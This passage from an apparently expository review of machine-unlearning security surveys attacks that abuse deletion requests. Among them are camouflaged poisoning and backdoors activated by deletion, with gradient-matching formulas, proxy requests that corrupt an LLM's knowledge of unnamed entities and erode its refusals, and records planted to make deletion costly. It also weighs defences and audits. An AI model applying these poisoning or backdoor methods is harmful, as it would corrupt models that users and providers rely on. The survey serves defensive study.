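For Llama, the remedy restored scores on questions with "please" to at least their level after an honest request. It helped Mistral much less. Under NPO, for instance, Mistral's score on those questions rose from 0.012 to 0.198, far below the 0.556 it had after an honest request, and its score on ordinary questions fell from 0.584 to 0.438. The remedy also sometimes weakened forgetting. With gradient ascent on Llama, the score on the material to be forgotten rose from 0.008 to 0.199.

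The provider also has to choose $\mu$ without knowing whether a request is malicious. Ren and colleagues used values from 2 to 40 for different models, methods and datasets. An attacker who knew about the remedy might also find a way around it.

Two familiar defences did worse overall. Discarding the forget examples with the highest loss didn't stop the attack, because the reworded questions didn't stand out. Further training on clean data after unlearning restored some of the lost performance but also brought back some of the forgotten material. The average score on that material rose above 0.3 for both models.

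### From image classifiers to language models

Huang and colleagues wrecked a classifier with ten altered images, but they tested only images and only methods based on gradient ascent, and they leave language models to future work. Their result is not enough reason to expect that ten altered sentences would wreck a large language model.

Huang and colleagues' search relies on being able to change each pixel by a tiny amount. Text doesn't allow this because words are discrete, so an attacker would have to try substitutions. Simulating the unlearning of a model with billions of weights also takes far more computation than simulating it for a small classifier. An attacker could run this simulation on an open-weight model, but for a closed one would have to rely on examples crafted against another model transferring to it. In the experiments, the provider also unlearned in one large step, whereas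 language-model unlearning usually takes many small ones.

The weakness carries over to language models, because a provider can also train one against text that was never in its corpus. Ren and colleagues' attack shows that someone can deliberately exploit the forget set without any search or access to the model, and the attack is harder to notice than a collapse. The image results are therefore good evidence that providers shouldn't unlearn unchecked examples, though they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a language model would lose.

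### What retain sets and release tests can catch

Adding a retain loss or a drift penalty hardly helped the image classifiers. In the worst cases, accuracy on retained images still fell by 89 to 97 percentage points. But these safeguards had little chance to work, because a request of 100 images or fewer involved only one unlearning step. The drift penalty compares the new model with the old one, and the two are identical before the first step, so the penalty has no effect on that step. The retain loss also has little effect when the model already fits the retained images well. With more steps, both might repair some of the damage.

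Another approach, used in *SAUL* (2026), is to set a condition for when the model has forgotten enough, so that the method can stop training it to forget once it meets that condition. This might limit the harm from fabricated text, since a model that never learned a passage may meet the condition from the start. It may not help with altered versions of things the model does know. The paper also warns that too strict a condition can damage the model's other abilities, and that providers still need to evaluate the model afterwards.

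A basic accuracy test before release would catch the worst attacks on image classifiers, such as one that cuts accuracy from over 90% to 3.6%. A provider that has kept the old version can go back to it, but the attacker would still have wasted the provider's time and computing power. If the provider had processed many requests together, it would also have to find the bad one while honest requesters waited.

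Overall accuracy can hide an attack on a single class. Using CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues altered half of the training pictures of apples and looked at 71 test apples that the original model had recognised. The model still recognised 54 of them after an honest request, but only 2 after an altered request aimed at making it confuse apples with sweet peppers. In a similar test without a chosen wrong label, overall accuracy was 49.1%, compared with 49.7% after the honest request. A provider would have to test each class separately to see the problem.

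Language models have no short list of classes to check. Honest unlearning also does enough damage to hide an attack. Llama scored 0.940 on ordinary questions before unlearning and 0.702 after an honest request with gradient ascent, so a provider that saw 0.752 after the altered request would have no reason to suspect an attack. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that all current methods fail to preserve overall performance, and *Unlearning's Blind Spots* reports that methods often damage data similar to what they erase. A provider therefore needs to know how large a drop in performance to expect from an honest request of the same size and subject.

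Tests of general knowledge may also miss damage to a language model's safety training. *Refusal Is Not an Option*, by Song, Kim and colleagues, studies unlearning requests that look legitimate but weaken this training, so a provider should also check that the model still refuses dangerous prompts.

The provider's one advantage is that it can read the forget set before testing. It could identify ordinary words that are unusually common there, add them to its standard test questions, and see whether the scores fall. This would probably have exposed the extra "please", but it would miss signals the provider didn't think to look for, such as a writing style or an unusual combination of common words.

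## Requests for genuine records that still cause harm

A provider could defend itself against invented and altered examples by refusing to unlearn anything it can't find in its training data. But finding a record there doesn't prove that the model will still work properly once the record is gone.

### Deleting the examples that hide an attack

Suppose a toy content filter reduces every image to a single number and labels a new image safe or unsafe depending on whether its number is closer to the average of the safe training images or of the unsafe ones. The safe training images are 2, 3 and 4, which average 3, and the unsafe ones are 7, 8 and 9, which average 8. The dividing line is halfway between them, at 5.5, so the filter blocks an image with a value of 5.6.

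An attacker who wants that image to get through contributes two more safe images, 5 and 1, which leave the safe average at 3. The attacker then asks for the 1 to be deleted. The safe average rises to 3.5, the dividing line moves to 5.75, and the filter lets the 5.6 through.

Both images were genuine training data with correct labels, and the attacker was entitled to withdraw one of them. Retraining from scratch protects a provider from fabricated examples, but here it gives the same result and completes the attack, because the 5 is still in the training set.

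Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Poison*, call this camouflaged poisoning. The poison is a set of training examples that make the model misbehave, and the camouflage is a second set that cancels their effect. In their example, an attacker waits until just before an election, then requests deletion of the camouflage so that a platform's filter lets through a compromising image of a politician. Ordinary poisoning takes effect as soon as the provider deploys the model, so the attacker has little control over the timing.

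The simplest camouflage is a copy of each poison example with the opposite label. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for an image $x$, let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the loss be $-y f(x)$. A poison example with label $1$ adds $-f(x)$ to the total loss, and its copy with label $-1$ adds $f(x)$. These terms cancel for any model weights, so the pair has no effect on training. Once the provider deletes the copy, only the poison's term remains. The cancellation is exact only for this simple loss, and a provider could catch the attack by looking for images that appear with both labels.

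Di and colleagues' main method keeps the labels correct and slightly changes the pixels instead. For a target image $x^*$, the attacker looks for small changes $\Delta_i$ to $P$ ordinary images such that

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x^*, y_{\text{wrong}}) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The left side is the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label for the target. The right side is the average gradient on the altered images. If the two match, training on those images also teaches the model the wrong label, even though the target isn't among them. The attacker makes the camouflage in the same way, but with the target's correct label on the left.

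### How often the camouflage works

Di and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, retraining from scratch after each deletion. The poison and the camouflage each made up 0.6% of the data, or about 300 images. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time on four network architectures and about 30% of the time on two others. The model's accuracy barely changed at any stage, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

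The attack was less practical on two datasets of larger photographs, where the poison worked in only 25% to 50% of runs even though the attacker altered about 13% of the training data.

Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is dangerous, because the attacker can rehearse in private and submit only a set that works. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts give about an 89% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). The argument assumes that a rehearsal predicts the effect on the provider's model. In the main tests, the attacker knew the model's architecture and could compute gradients on a trained copy. The attack also transferred to other architectures.

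Defences against the method used to make the poison might stop this version of the attack, but Di and colleagues note that an attacker could switch to another method. A provider could also delete everything a contributor supplied whenever that contributor withdraws anything. In the toy example, this would remove the 5 along with the 1. But it wouldn't stop an attacker who used two accounts, and an honest person who wanted to withdraw one photograph would have all of their photographs deleted.

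### Backdoors that become active after a deletion

Di and colleagues' attack changes the model's label for one chosen image. A backdoor is more flexible, because the attacker can add its trigger to any input. *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) uses influence, an estimate of how much each training example affects the model, to design camouflage for a backdoor. Deleting the camouflage activates the backdoor.

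Later papers relax the attacker's requirements or move the attack to new settings. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares the poison and the camouflage without access to the provider's model. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), all the planted images have correct labels, and the attacker needs to withdraw only some of the camouflage. *BadFU* (2025) applies the idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A malicious participant trains on both the poison and the camouflage, then makes a seemingly legitimate unlearning request.

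The provider in *ReVeil* checks for poisoning after training, when the camouflage is still hiding the backdoor. A provider would therefore need to repeat its checks after every round of unlearning, which adds work to each request.

*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs no camouflage. The attacker plants only enough poisoned images to create a weak backdoor, then strengthens it by choosing which of their contributed images to withdraw. With poison in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the trigger worked on 37.4% of test images before any deletion. An attacker who had contributed a tenth of the training data could raise this to 58.4% by withdrawing 1.6% of the training set, and one who had contributed half could raise it to 86.3% by withdrawing 3.9%. Withdrawing the same number of images at random resulted in rates of about 31%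 and 27%, so the choice of images mattered.

A backdoor that already works more than a third of the time is not really dormant, though a provider that doesn't know the trigger might miss it. The attack also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 90.8% to 86.1% in the smaller case and to 79.4% in the larger one. Few real contributors would own even a tenth of a training set.

In a camouflage attack, the attacker also crafts the examples in the unlearning request, so the provider can at least inspect them. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack that avoids this check. The attacker plants a weak signal across several classes, then asks the provider to unlearn clean examples without it. This amplifies the signal, presumably because fewer clean examples are left to counteract it. Inspecting the forget set won't reveal any poison because the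 poisoned examples are in the retained data.

Most of these studies involve classifiers trained on data that users contribute directly. To attack a language model, someone could publish poison and camouflage on the open web, but couldn't be sure that the provider would collect both. Di and colleagues found that their attack survived the random loss of some planted images, so a partial collection might be enough. None of these studies tested that on a large language model.

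### Making deletion expensive

Planted records can also do harm by making deletion slow. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) attack a method that guarantees a result close to that of retraining. For each deletion, the provider quickly updates the weights and adds to a bound on the accumulated error. When the bound passes a fixed limit, the provider retrains from scratch and resets the bound to zero.

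If $\beta$ is the bound, each deletion changes it by

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\, \lVert X\rVert\, \lVert \Delta\theta\rVert\, \lVert X\Delta\theta\rVert,$$

where $X$ holds the features of the remaining records, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss. A record whose removal moves the weights a long way therefore uses up much more of the allowance than an ordinary one. The attacker slightly alters records before contributing them, so that removing them will move the weights as far as possible.

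The table shows the average number of deletions that the provider could handle with quick updates before it had to retrain.

| Training data | Ordinary records | Attacker's records |
|---|---|---|
| Two handwritten digits | 132 | 8.15 |
| Ten handwritten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
| Readings from motion sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 |

Marchant and colleagues cite an earlier finding that retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick update. At that ratio, the average deletion from the two-digit model takes as long as 8.5 quick updates for ordinary records and about 110 for the attacker's. The attacker's deletions take thirteen times as long, but still much less time than retraining for every request. With other model settings, every malicious deletion triggered retraining, which eliminated the time saved.

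The planted records barely affected the model's accuracy, so the provider had no warning before the requests arrived. The attacker didn't need the provider's training data, because similar data worked about as well.

A provider could reject unusually influential records before training, but some genuine records are influential too. It could also add more noise during training, which allows a larger number of quick updates before retraining but can make the model less accurate.

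Marchant and colleagues tested only linear models. They point out that planted records can't slow down methods with a fixed number of steps, which would include gradient ascent on a language model if the provider sets the number of steps beforehand. But they warn that the records might cause a different problem for those methods, such as incomplete removal.

### Choosing which genuine records to delete

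An attacker who has planted no data can still choose which genuine records to withdraw. Huang and colleagues, who ruined image classifiers by submitting altered images for unlearning, also considered a safer procedure in which the provider finds the training image closest to each submitted one and unlearns that stored copy instead. The attacker's alterations then never reach the model.

In one experiment, 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 training images were drawn and each set was unlearned with gradient ascent, to test how much the choice of images matters. A typical set left the model with an error of 3.8% on the retained images, but the worst set, whose images were all genuine and unaltered, left it with 30.9%.

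This is much less damage than the altered images caused, and it came from the worst of 3,000 random draws. An attacker would have to find a harmful set and have the right to withdraw all ten images. Someone who contributed only 20 images could choose from 184,756 sets of ten, but those sets overlap heavily and may not include a very harmful one. Since a random draw produced this result, honest people could also submit a harmful set by chance, so a provider should test the model even after requests it has no reason to suspect.

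With gradient ascent, the choice of records mattered most for small requests. With retraining, larger requests were slightly riskier because the model loses more of its training data. Retraining without ten ordinary images out of 50,000 is unlikely to do much harm, so most of the danger in a small request comes from the approximate method.

Liu, Wang and colleagues used the same freedom of choice to create a backdoor without poisoning any data. Their attacker searches for two things together: a set of images to withdraw and a trigger that will work on the model once those images are unlearned. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where the provider unlearned with one step of gradient ascent, an attacker who had contributed a tenth of the training data withdrew about 1,050 images, or 2.1% of the training set. The trigger then worked on 72.3% of test images, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell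 from 91.0% to 87.1%.

The comparison attack used random withdrawn images and a random trigger, which worked only 1.8% of the time. This doesn't separate the effect of the withdrawn images from that of the trigger. Small, carefully designed changes to an image can fool many classifiers that have never unlearned anything, so the optimised trigger might sometimes have worked on the original model too. A better comparison would have tested the optimised trigger on the model before the deletion.

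The attack was weaker when the attacker had no access to the weights of the provider's model and had to build an imitation by querying it. The trigger then worked between 22.3% and 64.8% of the time, depending on the architectures of the two models.

Screening the training data for poison doesn't help against this type of attacker, because the data contains none. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* studies attacks that use harmless but unusually informative examples. None of the passive poisoning detectors in its CIFAR-10 experiments could identify these examples.

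### Damaging an entity that nobody named

An attacker can also harm a model's knowledge of one subject by asking it to forget others. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Proxy Unlearning Attack. The paper cites a 2023 study by Qian and colleagues in which crafted deletion requests made a classifier mislabel chosen inputs. The new attack applies a similar idea to language models and doesn't require the attacker to have contributed any training data.

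Suppose someone wants a chatbot to give wrong answers about Nintendo. A provider would refuse a stranger's request to forget the company, so the attacker looks through the entities the provider would agree to remove, finds some that the model represents internally much like Nintendo, and requests their removal instead. The provider makes the model unlearn them, confirms that it has forgotten them, and has no reason to check its answers about Nintendo.

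The attack relies on superposition. A neural network often has to represent more things than it has internal dimensions, so it represents them with overlapping directions. An update that changes how the model represents one entity can therefore also change its representations of other entities with overlapping directions. The inner-product formula from the experiment with fictitious authors predicts the same kind of spillover.

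To find overlapping entities, Li, Zhu and colleagues record the model's internal activity at each entity's name and average it over several standard prompts. They rescale these measurements to remove patterns common to most entities, then calculate the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two measurements point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Two entities count as overlapping if their similarity is at least 0.9 in any layer. The attacker ignores entities that overlap with almost everything, since unlearning them would damage the whole model.

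In this attack, the requester submits only names, and the provider unlearns what the model knows about them. A provider that compiles its own forget sets is therefore still vulnerable.

### How much the unnamed entities suffered

Li, Zhu and colleagues attacked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The attacker could choose from 100,000 entities in Wikidata, a public database. The targets came from collections of general facts, medical terms and descriptions of demographic groups. After the provider unlearned the requested entities with gradient ascent or NPO, another language model scored the attacked model's answers about each entity from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct).

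The table shows the average fall in that score. The last two columns compare the chosen entities with the same number picked at random.

| Model | Entities measured | Fall after chosen request | Fall after random request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Targets | 0.331 | 0.052 |
| Both | Unrelated entities | 0.082 | 0.027 |
| Llama | Targets | 0.420 | 0.042 |
| Llama | Unrelated entities | 0.097 | 0.005 |
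| Qwen | Targets | 0.242 | 0.062 |
| Qwen | Unrelated entities | 0.068 | 0.050 |

The chosen requests damaged the targets about four times as much as they did unrelated entities, and about six times as much as random requests did. But the two types of request were matched only in size, so the model may not have forgotten the random entities as thoroughly as the chosen ones. On Llama, the random requests hardly affected unrelated entities, which suggests that they changed the model much less overall. Weaker unlearning may explain some of the gap between chosen and random requests there.

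The comparison is fairer on Qwen, because both types of request did similar damage to unrelated entities. Scores for the targets still fell almost four times as far after the chosen requests, so the choice of entities seems to matter.

The evidence that superposition causes the damage is less clear. For a sample of pairs in Llama, the similarity between a target and its proxy was 0.9996 when the researchers used only the names, but 0.26 when the names appeared in questions. Pairs that included an unrelated entity scored about 0.13 on the same questions. The near-perfect match may partly reflect how the model processes a bare name, rather than the information it stores about the entity. An attacker could still use the method without knowing the cause, because it found entities whose removal harmed the targets.

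The wrong answers were often fluent. One attacked model described death as a 2008 video game, and another described Australia as a science fiction film. The damage could also affect the model's judgement. Before the attack, the model refused to help a spammer describe Nintendo as a medical technology provider, but afterwards it complied.

A reviewer would have trouble spotting such a request by reading it, because the names of the targets and their proxies shared little text and were only moderately similar in meaning.

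Gentler unlearning doesn't solve the problem. In one test on Llama with gradient ascent, a single pass over the forget set lowered the targets' score by 0.066 and the requested entities' score by 0.033. Eight passes lowered the two scores by 0.855 and 0.800, respectively. A provider that stopped early enough to protect the targets would also have left most of the requested knowledge in place.

An attacker without the provider's weights can look for overlaps in a related model. When Li, Zhu and colleagues chose the entities using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the larger model's score on the targets fell by 0.090 to 0.168. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell by 0.148 to 0.288, close to the result with full access to the weights. A provider that has never released an open model in the same family would probably be harder to attack.

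The bigger practical obstacle is that a requester can usually ask a provider to forget only themselves or works they own, not anything they like from a list of 100,000 entities. The attack found fewer vulnerable targets when the list was shorter, though a list of 10,000 still exposed 273 medical terms. It also did less damage with fewer requests. On Llama, one proxy per target lowered the score for demographic groups by 0.117, compared with 0.417 for sixteen. A lone attacker would therefore need accomplices or a provider with loose rules about who can request what.

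Retraining should largely prevent this attack, because the pages about Nintendo would still be in the training data and the new model would learn from them.

### Repairing the damage after unlearning

Li, Zhu and colleagues also propose a defence called Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP). The provider keeps a list of entities to protect. When a request arrives, it uses the overlap measure to identify those at risk. It then unlearns the requested entities as usual and trains the model to recover the protected ones.

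Simple retraining on the protected entities could also bring back the requested ones, because of the overlap that caused the damage. SAUP therefore continues gradient ascent on the requested entities during the repair and pushes the overlapping representations apart. It also removes the part of each repair step that would help the model remember what it should forget. If $g_V$ is the gradient of the loss on the protected entities and $g_U$ is the gradient for the requested ones, the repair uses

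$$g_V - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\langle g_V, g_U\rangle}{\lVert g_U\rVert^2}\right) g_U.$$

In a model with two weights, suppose $g_V = (3, 4)$ and $g_U = (1, 0)$. Changing the first weight would help the model recover both kinds of entity, so SAUP removes that component and uses $(0, 4)$. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the repair can't help the model recover the requested entities, so SAUP leaves $g_V$ unchanged.

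The table shows scores for Llama with gradient ascent before the attack, after it, and after the repair.

| Collection | Targets | Requested entities | Unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 0.842 → 0.498 → 0.800 | 0.830 → 0.377 → 0.590 | 0.760 → 0.588 → 0.687 |
| Medical terms | 0.830 → 0.505 → 0.810 | 0.810 → 0.522 → 0.655 | 0.743 → 0.670 → 0.660 |
| Demographic groups | 0.850 → 0.281 → 0.781 | 0.787 → 0.382 → 0.460 | 0.743 → 0.650 → 0.587 |

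SAUP restored most of the lost knowledge about the targets in all three collections, but for general facts it also undid almost half of the forgetting the provider had agreed to carry out. For demographic groups it undid only about a fifth, but the score for unrelated entities fell further during the repair.

On Qwen, SAUP raised the requested entities' scores by at most 0.075, and in two of six tests the scores fell. But Qwen had forgotten less, so SAUP had less forgetting to undo. For general facts with gradient ascent, the requested entities' score had fallen only from 0.828 to 0.670.

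These tests also favoured the defence, because the provider's protected list was the whole collection from which the attacker picked targets, and both sides used the same measure of overlap. SAUP was therefore certain to flag every target. A real provider would have to decide in advance what to protect, and an attacker could target something the provider had left out or use a different measure to find proxies.

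A provider could instead question the model about its protected entities after unlearning and repair whatever had got worse. Li, Zhu and colleagues tried this on Llama with NPO. Even with three per entity, the questions missed between 5% and 18% of the targets that the overlap measure had flagged, although some of those may not have been damaged much. The repair worked well for the targets, raising their score on general facts to 0.797, but it also brought the entities that were supposed to be forgotten back to 0.745. With SAUP, the scores were 0.740 and 0.585. Output tests are therefore a reasonable way to find damage, but it is harder to repair that damage without undoing the request.

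SAUP applies the same repair whether or not the requester is malicious. If the name of the man with the lawsuit overlapped with a protected entity, the repair could restore some of what the model knew about him. The provider would then have to decide how much of his request to leave unfulfilled to protect something he had never mentioned.

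## Auditing a request against the training corpus

A provider can keep out fabricated examples by checking each request against its training corpus. A full audit must also establish that the requester has a claim to the data, that the request includes only data covered by that claim, and that the provider then removed what it agreed to remove.

Suppose the man with the lawsuit submits ten web pages, and the provider finds seven of them in its corpus. One of the seven is about a namesake, so he has no claim to it. Another is a long report of a council meeting that gives his address once, so the provider agrees to remove only that paragraph. That leaves five pages and a paragraph to remove. After the update, he wants evidence that the provider removed them, but searching the corpus only establishes which pages were in it.

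### Matching images

The simplest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The provider can store hashes instead of full copies and compare them with the hash of each submitted file. Changing a single pixel changes an exact hash, so the check rejects altered images, but it also rejects a copy submitted in good faith if the requester's phone has compressed it.

Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes. One kind shrinks an image to a coarse grid and records which squares are lighter than average. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and similar images usually have similar lists. A provider that keeps the full images can also compare them pixel by pixel. With each method, the provider must choose how much a file may differ from a training image before it rejects the request.

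Huang and colleagues tested whether such methods could tell the altered images in their attack from legitimate copies. They applied four perceptual hashes, an embedding method called LPIPS, and pixel distance to 100 CIFAR images. To imitate legitimate copies, they re-saved the originals as JPEGs at several quality settings.

They scored each method by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called AUC earlier). This is the chance that the method finds a larger difference from the original in a randomly chosen malicious file than in a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

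Most methods scored above 0.7 when the attacker could change the pixels freely, but most scores fell, often well below 0.5, when the attacker limited the total size of the changes. The malicious files then looked closer to the originals than the honest copies did. LPIPS was highly effective against the unlimited attack but was the weakest method against the limited one. The limit made the attack only slightly less harmful.

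No threshold helps, as a small example shows. Suppose two honest copies differ from their originals by 3 and 5 units, and two malicious files differ by 2 and 4. The malicious file has the larger difference in only one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25. A threshold that accepts both honest copies also accepts both malicious files. The provider can't reverse the test and reject files that are too close to their originals, because that would reject perfect copies.

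These results depend on how much the copies submitted by honest requesters vary. A provider could require the original file and use an exact hash to reject every altered image. That might be reasonable for a service whose users upload their own photographs and keep the originals. But it would reject valid requests from many people whose pictures the provider collected from the web, since websites often resize and compress images.

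### Unlearning the stored copy

In Huang and colleagues' safer procedure, the submitted file serves only as a search query, and the provider unlearns its own closest copy.

The provider still needs a threshold, because every image, even one the provider never used, has a closest match. Otherwise, a request to forget a new photograph would remove a stranger's instead. Mistakes are less dangerous than before, though, because if a malicious file passes the check, the provider unlearns an ordinary training image. The main risk is now that the image belongs to someone else, so the provider should check the requester's claim against both the submitted copy and the stored one. It also shouldn't show the requester the match before that check, because that could disclose a stranger's record.

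To audit requests against the training corpus, the provider must keep a complete, searchable copy of it, which prolongs the storage risk that deletion is supposed to end. The audit also does not stop a requester from choosing a harmful combination of genuine records.

The same idea should help with language models, although finding the relevant passages in the corpus is difficult. If a provider had used the questions in Ren and colleagues' attack only to find those passages, and then unlearned the stored text, the added "please" would have had no effect.

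### Matching text

Two texts can convey the same information without sharing much wording. "The judge dismissed the case on Friday" and "On Friday the judge threw out the case" share no run of more than two words, so a search for either sentence would miss the other.

Many text searches look for shared n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule counts a text as part of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with the corpus. A small $n$ produces many false matches because unrelated documents share stock phrases, but with a large $n$, a few scattered edits can hide a copy.

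Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then looked for 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They found 151,598 such passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They removed these passages from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch, and prompted it with the same openings.

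Removing only exact copies of the passages from the corpus left new models able to complete as many as 40% of them. Removing every stretch of text that shared a run of five tokens with any passage cut the figure to about 1%, but it deleted 31% of the corpus, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter. Much of the text deleted by the broader filter presumably had little to do with the passages beyond a common phrase.

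Most passages that survived the exact filter came from pages built on templates, such as family-name histories, study-guide citations and moon-phase reports. Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. The few that survived the strictest filter were mainly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

A model's ability to recite a long, distinctive passage is good evidence that it trained on something very similar, but not that it trained on a particular file. A provider that can't find the requester's page should look for near-copies before denying that it used the material. Private facts probably appear in templates less often than moon phases do, though a court database or a people-search site could repeat a name and address in this way.

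The gap also lets dishonest people hide text. Liu and colleagues took passages too new to be in the models' training data and made many corrupted versions of each, for example by replacing tokens or switching letter case. The versions shared no n-grams of the chosen length with the original. After a little further training on them, models could reproduce the original, and larger models generally did so more easily. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, reproduced it when about half the tokens in each version were random. A developer could train on such text and truthfully report that an n-gram search for the original had found nothing.

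Embeddings can find paraphrases that share few words, but they bring back the problem of choosing a threshold. Two reporters who cover the same hearing will produce articles with similar embeddings, although neither copied the other. A person or another model would have to read the candidates and decide which belong in the request.

None of these searches is possible if the provider deleted the raw text after training. If the provider keeps the corpus secret, the requester cannot check a reply that the search found nothing.

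### Claims and scope

Finding a record doesn't show that the requester may have it removed. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a system for proving deletion, but had to assume that the provider can already confirm who is asking. Otherwise, one user could delete another user's data. Two people may also have contributed identical records, so their system attaches a unique identifier to each record when the provider receives it, and a request refers to one person's copy.

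Matching a request to data by identifier works for accounts and uploads, where somebody handed over the data, but it doesn't settle claims to text from the web. If a newspaper publishes an article about a man's lawsuit, the newspaper owns the article, the man is its subject, and a witness may appear in the same paragraph. An identifier shows which page is at issue, but not which of the three can ask for its removal.

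The provider also has to check the scope of the list, because a request can ask for too much even when the records are genuine and the requester has a claim to them. Removing the whole council report, for example, would protect the man's address, but the model would also lose whatever it had learned from the rest of the meeting. For a private fact, the provider can compare each passage with the fact and limit the list to sentences that state or clearly imply it. For an entity such as a company, the provider needs a written description of what to remove and what to keep.

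It makes sense to record a separate answer to each question for every item. If a provider only marks a page "rejected", nobody can later tell whether it failed to find the page, doubted the requester's claim or thought the request too broad. Failing to find a page might call for a better search, while wrongly doubting the claim or judging the request too broad calls for a different decision.

### Membership inference as evidence

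When nobody can search the corpus, the alternative is membership inference, which in its simplest form checks whether the model's loss on the text is unusually low. But *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this gives many false positives because some texts are easy for any model to predict. A model may predict a standard legal notice almost perfectly without having seen that particular copy.

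The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed it as a way to compare the audited model with many reference models, some of which trained on the text while the others did not. If $\ell$ is the audited model's loss on the text, the score is

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{the model trained on the text})}{p(\ell \mid \text{the model did not train on the text})}.$$

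Suppose the loss is normally distributed, with a mean of 2.0 in reference models that saw the text, a mean of 2.2 in those that didn't, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the audited model's loss is 2.0, the likelihood ratio is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. That is only weak evidence of membership, because many models that never saw the text would have a similar loss.

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge membership inference tests by how many members they find at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. A test can have a good average score even if it can't identify any single record with confidence. In unlearning, each false positive could lead a provider to train its model against text that was never in the corpus. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a test of a million unused pages would wrongly flag about 1,000.

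In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA on a much larger scale than anyone before them, training more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When they trained models in a typical way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUROC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. The test was more successful when models saw the data repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

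Even LiRA's most confident verdicts were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were. Picking 1,000 texts at random would have found about 500, since half the texts in the test were in the training data.

A provider's requests may contain far fewer members than that. A score in the top 1,000 multiplies the odds of membership by $713/287$, or about 2.5. If only one submitted text in ten had been in the training data, the starting odds would be 1 to 9, and a top score would raise the chance of membership from 10% to only about 22%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also finds that precision, the share of flagged records that really are members, drops substantially under realistic conditions, including a low share of members and models trained to avoid overfitting. It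 recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk, because the ranking remains informative even when individual verdicts are unreliable.

The verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to the text. Hayes and colleagues found that for many texts the chance of correctly identifying a member was close to 50%, and that the answer could flip when they changed the random order of the training data. So an auditor who tested the same text on two versions of a model could get opposite answers.

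*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests also often flag unused records that closely resemble a training record. In the paper's hypothetical court case, a company accused on the basis of such a test could discredit the evidence by showing that the test also flags records the company never used. This is less of a problem for a requester who only wants to know whether the model learned from something similar, but it matters if the provider needs to find a specific record.

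Auditors also learn little from membership about whether a model will reveal a text. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the members that LiRA had correctly identified among its top 1,000. The easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So a positive result doesn't show that a chatbot is likely to reveal the man's address, and the address may still be at risk after a negative result.

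These experiments stop at a billion parameters, and today's much larger leading models may behave differently. When Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed, larger models were easier to attack. But LiRA can require hundreds of reference models, so running it in this form on a frontier model would take too much compute. Weaker tests need less compute but, as Hayes and colleagues note, often do no better than guessing.

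### Why outsiders can't measure the error rate

An outsider has a further problem, even with an excellent test. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider an author who wants to convince a judge that a company used a book. The author must show that the test would rarely flag the book if the company had not used it. For a test that flags text $x$ when its score $T(f, x)$ falls in a range $S$, the false positive rate is

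$$\Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f, x) \in S\big],$$

where $D_0$ is the company's training data without the book. The probability is over the different models that training on $D_0$ could produce. The author doesn't know what is in $D_0$ and couldn't afford to train those models anyway.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from other texts that the model can't have seen, usually ones written after the training data was collected. But newer texts mention newer events and use different language, so a test may only be detecting their age. Zhang and colleagues also reject comparisons with an author's unpublished drafts. Reviewers quote a published book and readers discuss it, so the model may predict the published version better than the drafts even if it never trained on the book itself.

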